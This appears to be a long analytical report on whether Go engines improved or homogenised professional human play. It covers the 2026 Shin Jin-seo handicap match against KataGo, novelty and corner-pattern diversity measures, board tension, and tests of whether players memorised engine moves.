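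The positions may also have become harder, in which case an equal loss per move would mean greater skill. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals since 2016 have kept tension higher than professionals did between 2000 and 2015. However, they also found that human error rates in balanced games still rise steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. They conclude that people have learned to enter more complicated positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

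These replies show only that an improvement could have gone unnoticed. The evidence doesn't establish whether professionals have become better at the middle game. Even tuesdaybornwhale knows individual players who have clearly used engines to improve, and would have guessed, before reading the research, that people in general were probably getting a little better.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

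A complete game against an engine avoids many of these problems, because a player who opens well and then collapses will lose. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, in which he received a two-stone handicap.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July. He resigned as Black after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Two days later he won the second game by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. The game lasted 290 moves and about four hours and fifty minutes, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, from the same newspaper. Shin then won the third game by 11.5 points.

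Lantz reports that Shin beat the engine twice with a two-stone handicap. Some headlines about the match leave out the handicap, which makes it look as if he won on equal terms. Since Shin lost the first game, his wins must be the second and third, so the larger margin in the third did not come from a larger handicap. Nor does it necessarily mean that Shin played better than in the second game, because a player who is behind often takes risks that make the final margin worse.

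The match gives a rough idea of the present gap. With two extra stones, the best human player can beat KataGo at least some of the time, but three games are too few to establish that two stones make the contest even. If Shin's real chance of winning each game were only 25%, he would still win at least two of the three about one time in six. If it were 90%, he would still lose at least one about a quarter of the time.

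The second game is also some evidence about play after the opening. Shin was still ahead after 290 moves, against an opponent that had exploited his mistakes in the first game. But he started with a large lead and only had to keep some of it to win, so the result can't show whether he lost fewer points in the middle game than a champion of 2015 would have.

The two-stone match against KataGo in 2026 can't measure improvement because there is no comparable match from before 2016. Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo was against a different program and was played without a handicap. To measure improvement, we would need to know how many stones Lee would have needed in 2015 to win two of three games against the 2026 KataGo. If two would have been enough, the match is no evidence of progress, but if he would have needed three or four, the progress has been very large. No surviving record shows how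 many he would have needed.

Even a baseline for Shin himself would be hard to interpret. He was a teenager in 2016 and would probably have become much stronger over the next decade even without an engine. He is also an exceptional player, so his progress may not resemble that of other professionals. And because professionals train with KataGo, he may have learned to play against this particular program as well as to play better Go.

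The match could still become a baseline if several leading professionals played the same version of KataGo at two stones every few years, on the same hardware and with the same time limits. If they began to win most of their games, and later did so with only one stone, that would be evidence of stronger play over the whole game.

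## Did Go players' moves become more novel?

After 2016, professional Go players departed from previously recorded openings earlier in the game than before. Their new moves were also no longer much worse than their other moves. But new moves are too rare to account directly for more than about 3% of the improvement in openings. A Go position can also be new even when every part of it is familiar.

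### The novel move and the Novelty Index

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues borrowed a method from chess. They compared each game with all earlier games in their archive to find its novel move, the first move that made its sequence of moves different from that of every earlier game. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, because the study covers only the first 60 moves.

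If some earlier game began with the same nine moves but none continued with the same tenth, move 10 is the novel move and the index is 60 − 10 = 50. If the novel move were move 15 instead, the index would be 45.

Almost every Go game departs early from previously recorded games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the number of possible games after seven moves at more than 94 quadrillion. Both studies use the archive Games of Go on Disk, which held about 125,000 games in 2024. More than half of the novel moves in the 2023 study come before move 10, and 99% of the sequences are new by move 21. Since practically every game becomes new at some point, the index measures how soon that happens.

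In *Moves to Unique Game*, Kierulf (2017) separately measured when games became unique in the same archive, which then held almost 90,000 games. This happened most often at move 8, and the median was between moves 11 and 12. These points come later than those Shin and colleagues found, at least partly because Kierulf compared each game with later games as well as earlier ones. If other players later copied a new move, he did not count it as unique, whereas the Novelty Index still gives the first game a high score and gives lower scores only to the games that copied it.

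Kierulf made the count because two of AlphaGo's games against Ke Jie had become unique early, at moves 5 and 7. Only about 4% of professional games are unique by move 5 and 16% by move 7. He expected other players to copy those openings soon.

A move counts as novel if it has not appeared earlier in the archive, but the professional who plays it may have tried it many times in practice or online, or seen an engine play it.

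### The rise after 2016

Even if players never changed their habits, the index should fall over time. If an opening's ninth move was new in 1960 and two players repeat that opening in 1990, the ninth move is already in the archive, and their game may not become new until move 12. The index would then drop from 51 to 48. The archive also grew faster over time, and more than half of its games since 1600 were played after 2007.

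The index drifted downwards for decades, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues estimated the trend from each player's yearly median index, with fixed effects for players, so the rise isn't due to more adventurous newcomers replacing older professionals. A second measure of novelty, in their appendix, rose similarly. Because the archive kept growing, the rise in the index probably understates how much players changed their openings.

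The ZME Science news article *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback* reports that the share of games with novel strategies rose from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018. An article that Knotwilg translated for an online Go forum in *AI makes humans better* gives 62% for 2016 and the same 88% for 2018. These figures probably count only games that became new before some early cut-off, because nearly every game eventually contains a novel move. If both starting figures are right, novelty did not increase in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and rose only once players could get engines of their own. But one of the articles may have the year wrong.

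The Novelty Index compares a game only with past games, so it can rise without players becoming more adventurous, and even while they become more like one another. If most professionals switched around the same time to a few openings that the archive barely covered, their games would differ from recorded games early on, even though they were all playing alike. The index would then fall again as games in the new style accumulated. This is a real possibility, because Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that the diversity of play fell after engines arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also describes the disruption to the first moves of the game as modest and short-lived.

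### Were the new moves any good?

To relate novelty to quality, Shin and colleagues ran a regression on the DQI of every move in their data, with fixed effects for players and move numbers. The coefficients were +0.598 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived, −0.608 for novel moves and +0.515 for the interaction between the two.

For a novel move played after engines arrived, all three terms apply and add up to 0.505 (0.598 − 0.608 + 0.515). The table compares each kind of move with an ordinary move played before engines arrived.

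| | Before superhuman engines | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Novel moves minus other moves | −0.608 | −0.093 | |

Before 2016, a novel move gave up about 0.6 more points of win rate than other moves at the same stage. This is expected if players repeat moves that have worked and if some moves have no precedent because they are bad. After engines arrived, the difference shrank by about 85%, to 0.09 points. That is very small in practice but unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the errors in the two estimates behind it fully reinforced each other, it would still be more than two and a half standard errors from zero.

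Novel moves contributed more than known moves to the improvement in decision quality, but their average quality was still slightly lower. Some accounts of the study wrongly suggest that novelty became an advantage. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than known moves. Even tuesdaybornwhale, who rejects the study's conclusions, describes the regression as finding a positive correlation between novelty and quality.

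"Known moves" is also a misleading name for the comparison group, because only the first departure in each game counts as novel. If it comes at move 10, the next 50 moves go into the comparison group, although they too belong to a sequence that no earlier game contains. Most of the "other moves" in the table come after their game's first departure.

Novel moves may have improved more partly because they come early in the game. Nearly all of them are in the first 20 moves, whereas Shin and colleagues found no improvement in moves 51 to 60. If those last ten moves gained nothing, the other 50 must have gained about 0.73 points on average, about 0.13 more than the regression's estimate of 0.598 for non-novel moves. Coming early could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the interaction term. The fixed effects for move number control for constant differences between early and late moves,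 but not for differences in how much they improved. A regression that let the gain vary by move number would show how much of the interaction remains.

### How much of the improvement came from novel moves?

Each game has one novel move, so novel moves make up about one in 60 of the moves in the data, or 1.7%. Their gain of 1.113 points adds 1.113/60, or about 0.019 points, to the average gain over all moves. That average is about 0.606 points, so novel moves directly account for around 3% of it. If novel moves had improved only as much as other moves, the average gain would have been 0.598 points.

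So the direct effect can't justify the study title's claim that superhuman engines improved human decisions "by increasing novelty". If the claim is right, novelty must also have improved the other 98% of moves.

Imitation is the most plausible way for novel moves to improve play beyond their direct share. Suppose a professional finds a twelfth move that is two points better than the usual one, and thirty others then repeat it in the same opening. The regression counts one novel move and thirty ordinary ones, so nearly all the benefit appears as an improvement in ordinary moves. We should therefore expect a low direct share whenever good ideas spread. The same would happen if all 31 players had taken the move from an engine. Whether they did is a separate question from how new the move was to the archive.

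A novel move could also improve the moves that follow it in the same game. A player who has prepared a new idea before the game knows the resulting positions well and should make fewer mistakes in them, but the opponent finds them unfamiliar and may make more. The DQI averages over both players, so the overall effect on quality isn't obviously positive.

In the discussion that Knotwilg started, another player, jeromie, suggested a way engines might encourage experimentation. Before engines, the main evidence about a new idea was whether it won games, and a player could lose because of a later mistake even when the idea was sound. An engine evaluates the move itself, so players can test ideas in private and keep the good ones for serious games. This would explain why the penalty for novelty shrank, since players would discard the worst new moves before using them in tournaments. Knotwilg thought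 the idea was valid but did not recognize it in his own play. He also pointed out that a player who follows an engine's patterns instead of a teacher's has changed only where the patterns come from. Both are amateurs, and neither claims to know how professionals train.

Engines could also have raised novelty and quality independently. According to tuesdaybornwhale, more than ten moves are usually about equally good early in a game. Engines encourage variety by showing players that all these moves are playable, and they also show which habitual moves are mistakes. Players then depart from old games sooner and play better, but they would have improved just as much by correcting the mistakes and otherwise keeping to familiar openings. Both trends would look much as they do in the data.

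The regression can't separate these explanations, partly because it classifies each move as novel or not, while the finding of rising novelty is based on the Novelty Index, which measures how early the novel move comes. A more direct test would be whether the players whose index rose most also improved most in their other moves. Another would be to take games by the same player in the same year and compare the later moves when the novel move came early with the later moves when it came late.

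Shin and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the title. In their discussion, they leave open whether engines improved decision quality by increasing novelty or in some other way, and how the novel moves of the two periods differed in kind. Later work sometimes leaves out these caveats. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites the result as suggesting that engines enabled Go players to devise unexplored strategies, "leading to improved gameplay".

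### New boards made of familiar corners

The measure may not suit Go. In chess, the whole position matters for the next move, and serious players memorize whole positions, so a new move can take them beyond what they have memorized. Go players instead memorize standard patterns for each corner, and early in the game these patterns hardly affect one another. Two players can therefore reach a new board position by combining well-known patterns.

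This can happen even with a small number of patterns. If players used only twenty in each corner, they could combine them in 20^4, or 160,000, ways, which is more than the number of games in the archive. Players can also reach each combination in many orders, because they often leave one corner unfinished to play in another.

tuesdaybornwhale gives an example from a practice game. An online database of 80,000 games showed that it had become new at move 7. Yet by move 36 neither player had made a move that they hadn't already memorized for that part of the board. The Novelty Index would be 53, although by the player's own account nobody had invented anything.

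Two professional games in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, one from 1916 and the other from 2017, show the same thing. They begin with the same three moves and differ at the fourth. Both later contain the same five-move sequence in the upper left corner, at moves 8 to 12 in the 1916 game and moves 10 to 14 in the 2017 game. If these were the only two games in the archive, the 2017 game would have an index of 56, even though it repeated a corner pattern at least a century old.

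According to tuesdaybornwhale, Shin and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the measure is a bit too simple for Go. The problem is worst for claims about individual moves. Many of the "novel" moves in the regression must be standard moves that completed a new combination, so the smaller penalty is weak evidence that players became better at inventing moves. This also weakens any argument that moves played after a novelty must reflect fresh thinking.

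The objection is weaker against the trend. Players were already combining familiar patterns in 1990, so this habit alone can't explain why games began to diverge from previously recorded games sooner after 2016. Something about openings changed, but it could have been how players combined patterns. For example, if they began to leave corners unfinished more often, the index would rise even if they played no new corner patterns.

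Some of the patterns were certainly new at the local level. DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner the opponent has already claimed, at the point three lines from each edge. The textbook sequence that follows had a longstanding bad reputation in the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early anyway, and DeepMind judged the move sound on closer inspection. A professional who adopted it was departing from accepted corner play, regardless of the position elsewhere on the board.

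The Novelty Index gives the same score to an early 3-3 invasion and to a new pairing of two old patterns if they come at the same move number. A better index for Go would record when each corner pattern first appeared. A good basis would be the definition in Choi and colleagues' 2025 study, which treats the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern. Applying this index to the games since 1950 would show whether players after 2016 adopted new corner patterns faster than before or mostly rearranged old ones.

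## Did Go play become more uniform, and did its style change?

Professional Go became much more uniform in the corners after strong engines became public. The four most common corner patterns had made up about a tenth of all those that professionals played, but soon the top four made up more than a third. The first two moves did not narrow in this way, though their variety had already been falling since the mid-1980s. Professionals also leave more of the board unsettled at once than they did before 2016, but that change began before engines were strong.

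### A few corner patterns took over

Choi and colleagues studied 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They treated the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern, and focused on the corner where the players first fight, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners. For each year, they calculated each pattern's share of all patterns played.

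The most popular pattern of the engine period had almost never appeared before 2017, but shortly afterwards it accounted for 18.7% of use. Four of the engine period's top five patterns had been rare in the earlier period, and the previous top five quickly became obsolete. The combined share of the top four patterns had stayed between about 8% and 13% for some fifteen years, then rose to 37%.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This means variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20 (1 divided by the HHI).

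The HHI squares each pattern's share, which gives the most common pattern a lot of weight. A share of 18.7% contributes 0.035, or about 70% of the new HHI if both figures peaked in the same year, so that pattern could have caused most of the rise. But the other patterns also became more concentrated. If we exclude the most common one and recalculate the remaining shares, the HHI is still roughly 0.02, equivalent to about 45 equally common patterns, which is far below 200.

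Like the studies of move quality, this study has no control group. Its evidence that engines had an effect is that the concentration of patterns barely changed for a long period before 2017, even as star players came and went and ordinary Go software improved, and then jumped just as engines became available. That is hard to explain in any other way.

Choi and colleagues also report that the new patterns are fairer to both sides, because the win rate varies less over the eight moves. This evidence is weak, since the win rates come from an engine much like those the players learned from.

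The size of the convergence is less certain than its direction. Only 52,507 of the games, or three quarters, contributed a pattern. The researchers drop any sequence in which one player moves twice in a row in the corner because the other has played elsewhere. DeepMind explains that in its early 3-3 invasion, AlphaGo omitted some exchanges of the textbook sequence and left the corner unsettled, which kept two ways to continue later. If professionals began to leave corners at many different points, the study would miss that variety and overstate the convergence. Counting the dropped sequences in each year would show whether this happened.

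The study also found that players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game. Choi and colleagues attribute this to preparation, since a player who has studied a pattern with an engine at home has little to work out at the board. Extra thinking time should improve later moves even if players learned nothing new about them, so it is surprising that the studies of move quality found so little improvement after the opening.

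### How novelty can rise while diversity falls

A fall in diversity is compatible with the rise in the Novelty Index after 2016. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on creative work by people and machines, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement in their field comes from confusing the two.

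Suppose ten players each use a different old pattern. Every pattern has a share of 0.1, so the HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Six of the players then adopt a new pattern revealed by an engine, and the other four keep their own. The HHI rises to 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. Novelty has risen sharply, because six of the ten players now use a pattern that nobody used the year before, but the group has become much less varied.

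If nobody changes anything the following year, the pattern is no longer new and novelty drops to zero. The HHI stays at 0.40.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players using a pattern nobody used the year before | | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Equivalent number of equally common patterns (1/HHI) | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Change in the mix since the year before (0 = none, 1 = complete) | | 0.6 | 0 |

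The real Novelty Index would fall more slowly than this, because it compares whole-board sequences, not single corners.

Players' accounts fit the example quite well. In April 2017, DeepMind quoted the Chinese professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore" and that everyone was trying out untested styles. By 2026, Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* was describing uniform openings that many players and fans find repetitive. Zhou spoke while the new moves were still new, as in year 2 of the example, and the later complaints roughly match year 3.

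Lee Sedol has complained more specifically that engines have reduced the variety of personal styles. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* quotes him as saying that "everyone is trying to imitate the ai style", and agrees that engine-inspired moves are increasingly common among top players.

The HHI can't show whether Lee is right about personal styles. In year 1 of the example, each player had a favourite pattern. If each had instead rotated through all ten patterns, the HHI would still have been 0.10, but nobody would have had a recognisable style. Choi and colleagues conclude that players now put the engine's advice above their own preferences, but figures for the whole profession can't establish that. A better test would be whether a computer can identify players from their corner patterns less reliably in recent games than in games from 2015. Lee's view is still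 plausible, because players have less room to differ when a few patterns account for most of the use.

### Four centuries of first moves

Youngblood and colleagues warn against blaming engines for the loss of variety in Go. They rely on *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, in which the anthropologist Bret Beheim analyses 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The study looks mainly at the first two moves, Black's opening stone and White's reply. Players have used only 256 combinations, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and eight of them make up 90% of the games.

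Beheim measures variety with the formula exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of each combination. Like 1/HHI, the result is an equivalent number of equally common options, but the most popular option counts for less. In the ten-player example, this measure would fall from 10 to 3.4, while 1/HHI falls to 2.5. Recent years have far more recorded games than earlier ones, so Beheim repeatedly draws 100 games at random from each period and averages the results.

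Variety in the first two moves peaked in the early 1980s. Around 1985, one opening spread very quickly and displaced many rarer ones. In this opening, the players start in neighbouring corners, each on the point four lines from the two nearest edges. Variety then fell to a low in 1996 and a lower one in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. After engines arrived, variety rose moderately.

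The mix of first moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves three to five show a similar pattern. The study measures the rate of change by comparing the mix of moves in each period with the mix in the period before, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two mixes and then calculates how far each lies from that average, so it is zero if they are identical.

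The study describes this disruption as modest and short-lived. It was modest compared with the change in the 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen abandoned openings that had been standard for generations. Most of their experiments disappeared after the Second World War, and that shift was also much larger than any since 2016.

When the Jensen–Shannon divergence returns to normal after a short-lived rise, openings have stopped changing so quickly, but players may still be using the new ones. In the ten-player example, the divergence (last row of the table above, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.6 in the year when six players adopt the new pattern and zero the year after, although all six are still using it. Comparing the mix of openings in 2024 directly with the mix in 2015 would show how much of the change has lasted.

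Cerioli and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of a period of rapid change after AlphaGo, followed by stabilisation. This describes the divergence figures more accurately than "short-lived disruption" does. But both descriptions come from that one study, so the evidence is no stronger for being cited in two 2026 papers.

### Why variety was falling before engines

Beheim suggests that the way players were connected explains much of the earlier decline in variety. The study links players who met in a match and uses an algorithm to find groups whose members often played one another. As variety fell, many small groups gave way to a few large ones. Variety peaked when there were about half as many players as now, and it was lowest when the population was largest.

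The reasoning is that separate groups can each keep their own ideas, whereas a well-connected population soon settles on the same few. The study gives an example from 1996, when Go Seigen, by then one of the most respected players of the century, criticised a certain eighth move in a popular opening. The move had a respectable record of wins and had been gaining popularity for years, but it vanished from professional play shortly after his verdict, without any engine involved.

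The network explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two trends coincided in one history, and many other things in Go changed over the same decades. Youngblood and colleagues are right that AlphaGo can't have caused a fall in variety that began in the 1980s. But they go too far if they mean that the same process explains what happened in the corners. Concentration there was flat from 2003 to 2016, even while variety in the first two moves was falling to its 2012 low, and the structure of the player network did not change suddenly in 2017.

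The connections between players may still have strengthened the effect of engines, because players who meet often soon see what works. Go Seigen could judge only a few moves in public, whereas an engine gives every professional who consults it much the same evaluation of any corner sequence.

### Do the two studies conflict?

After 2016, variety rose slightly in the first two moves and fell sharply in the corner patterns. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different choices. Beheim measures where players place their first stones, and Choi and colleagues measure what players do once they start to fight over a corner. If professionals in 2019 chose the same first two moves as in 2015 but all answered an invasion in the same way, Beheim's figure would stay the same and the HHI would rise sharply.

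It also makes sense that engines would affect these choices differently. If many early moves are about equally good, as tuesdaybornwhale holds, an engine gives a player little reason to prefer one first move over another. But in an eight-move exchange the players have eight chances to go wrong, so an engine can find mistakes in most of the patterns people used to play.

Beheim's own data, which also trace how games branch over their first seven moves, support this reading. Games that began with the popular opening in neighbouring corners developed many more continuations between 1992 and 2015 than in previous decades, but the number shrank again after engines arrived. The first two moves alone do not show this narrowing.

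The studies disagree in their general conclusions. Beheim calls the influence of engines on opening theory relatively small, while Choi and colleagues describe a significant loss of diversity. The corner result deserves more weight in judging whether professional play became more uniform. A corner pattern covers eight moves and a board has four corners, so these patterns make up a large part of the opening, while the first two moves make up very little of it. Beheim also maps games by their first 50 moves and finds no major new clusters after AlphaGo. But where a game falls on that map depends mostly on its first few moves, so the map would not show whether players had converged on the same corner patterns.

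In 2021, the ten most common corner patterns still made up more than half of use even among the lowest-ranked tenth of professionals, and the convergence was stronger among top players. The corner data end that year, three years before Beheim's, and the convergence may have eased since. Extending the count to 2026 would show whether professionals have begun to look for alternatives now that everyone knows the same patterns.

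### More of the board in play at once

Counting patterns works only in the opening, because later positions hardly ever repeat. To compare whole games, Cerioli and colleagues use tension, their measure of how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another.

The calculation starts with KataGo's estimate of who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for certainly White to +1 for certainly Black. The researchers divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested areas, meaning empty regions whose ownership is still in doubt. They then add a stone at a random empty point for the player whose turn it is, and see how the expected ownership changes around each group and area. They do this five times. If the same added stones repeatedly shift the ownership of two parts of the board together, those parts depend on each other.

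The strength of the link between two parts is

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19.

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in ownership, and d is the distance between the two parts in grid steps. L sets how quickly links weaken with distance, and shrinks as the board fills up. The factors E₁ and E₂ strengthen links between groups that are easy to capture, and links to large contested areas.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It reflects how strongly a disturbance can spread from one part to the next. If only two parts are linked, with strength w, the tension is w. Three parts linked in a row give about 1.4w, and three that are all linked to one another give 2w. Tension rises both when links get stronger and when more parts are linked. The researchers add up the average tension over the first 200 moves for each period and call the total the tension load.

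Professional games since 2016 have higher tension than earlier ones, close to that of Leela Zero's games. When the engine plays with 200 simulations a move, its games have only slightly higher tension than the professionals' around the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that human play has moved towards that of engines.

High tension alone does not indicate good play, since random moves produce more of it than professionals do. Beginners produce even more, because they fight in close contact and leave many weak groups. The researchers also compare how far each move is from the last one and how many stones the players capture. On these two measures, modern professionals are close to the strong engines and far from both beginners and random play. They have moved closer to the engines mainly by capturing more stones than earlier professionals did.

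The rise in tension looks more like a change of style than a by-product of greater skill. Tension in KataGo's play falls as longer searches make it stronger, so if professionals had only become better at the kind of Go they already played, their games would probably have become less tense. Tension also falls steadily as amateurs get stronger, but this is weaker evidence about professionals, who gave up beginners' needless fights long ago.

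But professionals have not copied everything about engines. A mixed set of programs from computer tournaments plays farther from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than people do. Modern professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. These programs are a poor model of what professionals study, since they range from amateur strength to superhuman. Their games also have much higher tension than Leela Zero's, probably in part because many are mismatches. Tension was also very high when KataGo played a version of itself limited to two simulations a move.

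The measurement seems sound. The shape of the results hardly changes when the researchers vary the length of KataGo's search or the way they choose the added stones, and Leela Zero gives broadly similar estimates of ownership. Whether engines caused the rise is much less certain, since the rise began around 2008. The upward trend from 1980 to 2026 is statistically clear (p = 0.002), but a straight line fitted to the whole period can't show a break in 2016.

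The sample is also small, at about 150 games per four-year period. All the games come from major tournaments with long time limits, so a shift to faster games is unlikely to explain the result, but a change in who was playing could explain some of it. Player fixed effects, which the studies of move quality used, would show whether the same professionals played tenser games after 2016 or whether players with a more complicated style replaced others. I suspect engines strengthened a trend already under way, since tension peaked in the years just after AlphaGo and has stayed above its old level.

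The new corner play may be part of the reason. AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion leaves the corner unsettled, so later moves can still affect it. Professionals could therefore be playing more alike in the corners but reaching more complicated positions afterwards. Whether those later positions have also become more alike is unknown, because average tension can rise whether or not the games resemble one another.

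## Did players copy the engines or learn the ideas behind their moves?

The Go records don't show how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from understanding. Shin and colleagues ran five tests for memorisation in their 2023 study, and all five gave evidence against it. But the tests looked for memory of whole games, whereas Go players memorise corner patterns, so all five could miss a player who had memorised an engine's corner patterns. Experiments on other tasks show that people can apply what they learn from a machine to new problems, though the evidence from top players comes from only four chess grandmasters.

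### The memorisation hypothesis and its five tests

The memorisation hypothesis is that players improved only by remembering and repeating engine moves. On this view, a professional sees at home how KataGo replies to a move, plays the same reply in the next tournament, and understands the position no better than before. The DQI would still rise, because a repeated engine move scores 100.

Counting how often people play the engine's move can't show whether they copied it, because people can find the same move on their own. Go engines that learned by self-play arrived at many moves that people already played. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that the same happened in chess, where AlphaZero came to play many of the usual human first moves in roughly the usual proportions. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for situations where memorized moves should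 not help, and checked whether players' improvement stopped there.

| What Shin and colleagues examined | What memorisation predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of moves that differ from KataGo's choice (about 60% of all moves) | No gain, because these moves are not copies | A gain |
| Quality of moves after the 20th | No gain, because almost every game is new by then | A gain |
| Quality of replies when the opponent departs from KataGo's choice | No gain, because the game has left the line the engine showed | A gain |
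| Novelty among moves that differ from KataGo's choice | No rise, because only copied engine moves should be new | A rise |
| Novelty after adding 600,000 engine moves to the archive | No rise, because copied moves would no longer count as new | A rise |

These results count against the simplest kind of copying, in which players memorise long sequences of the engine's first choices and play as before once the sequence ends. That kind of copying was never likely to explain much, because a player who had memorised only the engine's main line would usually have to abandon it within a few moves, when the opponent departed from it. If professionals match KataGo on 40% of their moves, and if matches were independent, an opponent would match it three times in a row only about 6% of the time (0.4³).

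The first test also has a statistical flaw, because copying alone can make a player's non-matching moves seem to improve. Suppose a player makes ten moves. Four match the engine, three lose 1 point each and three lose 6 points each, so the six non-matching moves lose an average of 3.5 points. The player then memorises the engine's answer to two of the positions where they lost 6 points, and changes nothing else. Those two moves now match the engine and leave the comparison, so the four remaining non-matching moves lose 1, 1, 1 and 6 points, an average of 2.25.

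The remaining moves would look better whenever memorising engine moves removed the worst mistakes first, but worse if players mostly memorised moves that were only slightly better than their own choices. Professionals did match the engine more often after 2016, so the group of non-matching moves changed, but it is unknown how much of the gain comes from this change. Shin and colleagues could check by comparing the same kinds of position before and after 2016, whether or not the player matched the engine.

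The fifth test is the weakest. If each engine game contributed its first 60 moves, the 600,000 moves amount to 10,000 openings, about a tenth as many as the human games in the study. Because Go games diverge so early, a professional who copied an engine's idea would rarely reproduce one of those openings move for move, especially since the opponent would also have to play the same moves. The test can detect players who repeat whole engine games, but it would miss nearly everyone who borrows part of one.

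### Players memorise corners, not boards

The Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that all five tests are based on a mistaken view of how memory works in Go. Players memorise each corner separately, so a board nobody has seen before may contain nothing they need to work out.

So the gain after move 20 doesn't rule out memory. By then the whole board is almost certainly new, but the corners may be entirely familiar, as they were in the practice game where both players were still using memorised moves at move 36. Replies to an opponent's deviation don't rule out memory either. If Black plays an unexpected move in one corner and White continues a memorised pattern in another, the study counts White's move as a reply to a deviation, even though White may have needed no new idea.

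Players also remember more than the engine's first choice. According to tuesdaybornwhale, experts roughly know which of the many nearly equal early moves the engine approves of. If a player memorises and plays the engine's third choice, which gives up 0.2 points of win rate, the study counts the move as uncopied because it doesn't match KataGo's choice, even though its DQI is 99.8. If an opponent plays the third choice, the study counts it as a deviation, but the player may well know the standard reply.

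The two tests of novelty fail for much the same reason. A memorised third choice counts as novel if it creates a combination of corners that isn't in the archive. Adding engine games to the archive changes little, because the player has copied only one corner and the other three will differ from those in the engine's game.

Memory could have produced all five results, but that doesn't mean it did. The evidence that experts play the opening mostly from memory comes from one competitive player's experience, and the essay gives no count of how many moves professionals know by heart. A player who has memorised many patterns must also choose the one that suits the rest of the board. Engines may have improved that choice, which would take more than repetition but less than a deep understanding of the game.

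The second and third tests still provide evidence against the explanation that players memorized whole games, but not against the explanation that they memorized corner sequences. Shin and colleagues could fix the third test by keeping only the replies played in the same corner as the deviation, and only when the deviation was rare in both human and engine games. A better reply to a move that hardly anyone had studied would be difficult to attribute to memory.

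The point at which the gain fades doesn't help much to distinguish copying from learning either. The gain seems to disappear between moves 50 and 100, about when positions in different corners begin to interact, as the local version of the memorisation hypothesis predicts. But it would fade at about the same time if players had learned ideas that apply mainly to the opening.

Some evidence suggests that players learned more than corner patterns. The higher tension in professional games since 2016 lasts well into the middle game, long after any memorised sequence has ended. Cerioli and colleagues argue that this is probably not due to simple placement habits, such as playing nearer the edge or farther from the last move, because professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction. They think engines helped players stop simplifying positions too early.

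But memorised moves can affect a game long after the player makes them. If a professional copies a pattern that leaves a corner unsettled, the corner may stay unsettled until move 120, and tension will be higher all that time. The rise in tension also began around 2008, before there were engines worth copying. Comparing games from before and after 2016 that had equal tension at move 60 could separate the two explanations. If the later games still became tenser than the earlier ones after that move, the players must have been doing something different in the middle game.

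### A test that could decide

Positions in which the memorised move is wrong are the most useful for telling copying from understanding. A corner reply may be good in most games, but a stone in the next corner can make it a mistake. A player who has only memorised the reply will play it anyway, but one who understands its purpose should see that it no longer works.

Researchers could run this test on existing games. For each corner position, they would find the reply professionals had chosen most often in the previous two years, ignoring stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo would then score that reply on the actual board. The researchers would keep the cases where the reply loses at least two points of territory because of stones elsewhere but is sound on most other boards. They would then count how often the same professionals avoided the mistake before 2016 and after 2017.

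There should be a clear increase if players understand the moves, and none if they rely on local memory. If players began to fall into these mistakes more often, that would be strong evidence of copying without understanding. The comparison should use corner patterns common in both periods, since mistakes in the new patterns might be easier or harder to see.

Professionals could also memorise some of the exceptions, but not many. If players used twenty patterns in each of the other three corners, a single corner pattern could have 20³, or 8,000, different surroundings, too many for anyone to memorise the right answer to each.

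The same idea would work as an experiment. Researchers would show professionals pairs of positions with an identical corner, where the usual reply is right in one and wrong in the other. This would show whether today's players know when the engine moves they use are right, though it couldn't test players as they were in 2015.

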